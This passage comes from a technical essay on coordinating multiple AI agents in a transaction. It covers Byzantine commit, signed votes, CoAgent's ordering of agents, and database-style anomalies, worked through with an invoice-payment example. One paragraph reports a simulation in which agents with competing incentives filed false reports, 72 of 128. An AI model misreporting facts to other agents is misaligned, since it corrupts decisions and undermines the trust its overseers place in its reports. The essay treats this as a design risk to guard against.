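1. The process at the top sends a deadline down the tree with the prepare message.
2. The votes come back up as before.
3. If every vote is yes and arrives in time, the top process starts a Byzantine agreement on "commit" among all the machines in its cluster, a closely connected group.
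4. Each process in the cluster commits if the agreement reaches it before the deadline, and otherwise aborts.

As long as there aren't too many faulty machines, a faulty coordinator can't give the working ones different decisions. Machines within the cluster also avoid blocking. In ordinary two-phase commit, a participant that has voted yes can't safely stop waiting when a timer runs out, but here it can, because the agreement reaches either all working machines in time or none of them.

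The method makes every machine in the cluster handle extra messages, even if it has no part in the transaction, and participants may have to hold their locks for longer. It doesn't work if the network splits inside the cluster. Processes outside the cluster still use ordinary tree commit and can block, because agreement across the whole system might add too much overhead. The three researchers hadn't implemented the method when they described it.

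This agreement protects only the decision. To protect the votes too, they suggest that participants sign them and that the coordinator include all the signed votes in the commit message. A participant that finds its vote misreported can then alert the others through a second agreement. Everyone has to wait long enough for both agreements, even when nothing is wrong.

Signed votes would be useful for the invoice even without Byzantine agreement, because if the votes passed through the orchestrator, it couldn't change the payment software's no to a yes. A signed vote could still contain a false statement, though.

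Passing facts from agent to agent adds another opportunity for false reports. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which one agent had information that a second agent needed but couldn't check. The agents had reasons to pursue both a shared goal and their own advantage, and 72 of 128 reports were false. This setup encouraged misreporting, so the rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary subagents with a common task. Still, the coordinator should get the supplier's account number from the company's records, not through a chain of agents. For a company with one coordinator on its own servers, this is probably a better use of effort than Byzantine agreement.

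### When agents change the same things

Agents can also interfere with each other even when all of them report honestly. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live cluster where three services were running a faulty version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair the faulty services, and agent B had to create a test copy of one of them. B looked up the service's version before A repaired it, and A listed the faulty services before B's copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the copy ran the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have run the correct version.

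Databases usually prevent this with locks or optimistic checks. With locks, an agent reserves everything it reads or changes until it finishes. With optimistic checks, it works freely but has to start again if something it read has changed. Lyu and colleagues give three reasons why these methods suit agents badly:

- A database transaction may take milliseconds, but an agent can spend minutes generating text while others wait for its locks. A restart throws all that work away.
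- Agents read broadly, often searching a whole code repository, so they conflict with each other more often.
- An agent often works on a live system that the software can't copy, so it can't keep changes private until the end or reliably roll them back.

CoAgent instead assigns the agents an order at the start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one at a time in that order. When an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, the runtime notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. If changes happen in the wrong order, the runtime undoes them with reverse actions prepared in advance and reapplies them in the right order.

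Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones. Without this rule, two agents could keep correcting each other forever. For example, one might keep setting *x* to half of *y* while the other keeps setting *y* to half of *x*.

Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials per pair:

| Method | Speed | Token cost | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
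| One agent after the other | 1× | 1× | No time saved |
| Both at once, uncoordinated | About 1.5× | About 1× | Only 13% of trials were correct |
| Locks | 1.04× | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic checks | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | An agent misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 trials |

In the test-copy example, agent B received the notification, changed the version in its copy and kept the rest of its work. The run took 33 seconds, compared with 64 with optimistic checks. The tests used an inexpensive model, and a stronger one might misjudge fewer notifications. But because every pair of tasks was designed to conflict, the results overstate how much an ordinary company would gain.

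This kind of repair is useful while a transaction is still open. If someone corrects the invoice amount, the email subagent can change that one number instead of starting again. Once the transaction is sealed, any repair requires a new transaction.

CoAgent can't undo payments or outside emails, so it holds them back until every earlier agent has committed. That could work badly with human approval, because one unanswered request would hold up every later payment, even to other suppliers. Atomix's rule suits approvals better, because a transaction waits only for earlier work on the same resources.

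CoAgent's guarantee covers independent agents, not subagents of the same parent. Moss's design handles subagents by passing each one's locks to the surrounding transaction when it finishes. After one subagent updates the supplier's record and finishes, the bank subagent can use the new record, but agents working on other invoices can't until the whole transaction ends. Keeping them out for 73 minutes while the manager is busy would be a nuisance, so a shadow copy and a late check for changes are usually better.

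### Work that outlives its basis

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, catalogs five ways in which agents that share data can go wrong:

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | Someone changes the account number while the bank subagent is writing the transfer |
| Phantom tool | The runtime removes the payment tool after the subagent has chosen it |
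| Causal cascade | A transfer stays staged after the coordinator aborts the update it was based on |
| Tool-effect reordering | The email goes out before the transfer |
| Split view | Two subagents read different copies of the ledger |

Khan describes these as closely related to known database problems. The new part is a set of computer-checked proofs that suitable runtimes prevent them. The proofs cover models of these runtimes and, in several cases, the running code.

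Causal cascade matters most for approvals. Suppose one agent stages a new account number for the supplier, and another stages a payment to that account in a separate transaction. The manager rejects the new number, but the payment stays staged. Khan's definition covers this case. A history contains the anomaly if, for some operation *j* and some earlier operation *p* that *j* relied on,

*p* has aborted and *j* has not.

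To prevent this, the runtime records which results each operation used. When one operation aborts, the runtime also aborts everything that relied on it, directly or indirectly. Khan tested this with models from three families, in sessions where a supervising agent could withdraw a plan after others had begun to build on it. The supervisor did so in 120 sessions, and the runtime prevented the anomaly in all of them. With one family, the supervisor never withdrew a plan, so the evidence comes from only two families. Khan hasn't yet tested the protections against phantom tools and reordering with live models.

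Khan also found that optimistic checks added much less overhead than Lyu and colleagues did. The checks added about 8% to token use on one workload and had no clear effect on the others, while locks raised costs by a factor of up to 1.6 with one model and 2.3 with another. The difference is probably because a retry repeats a single step in Khan's tests but the whole task in the CoAgent tests. This is a good reason to give each subagent a small job and check for conflicts when it finishes.

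The cascade has to happen before any action takes effect outside the company, because aborting a payment record doesn't bring the money back. So a transaction that relies on another's staged result, even one the manager has already approved, must not commit until the other has committed.
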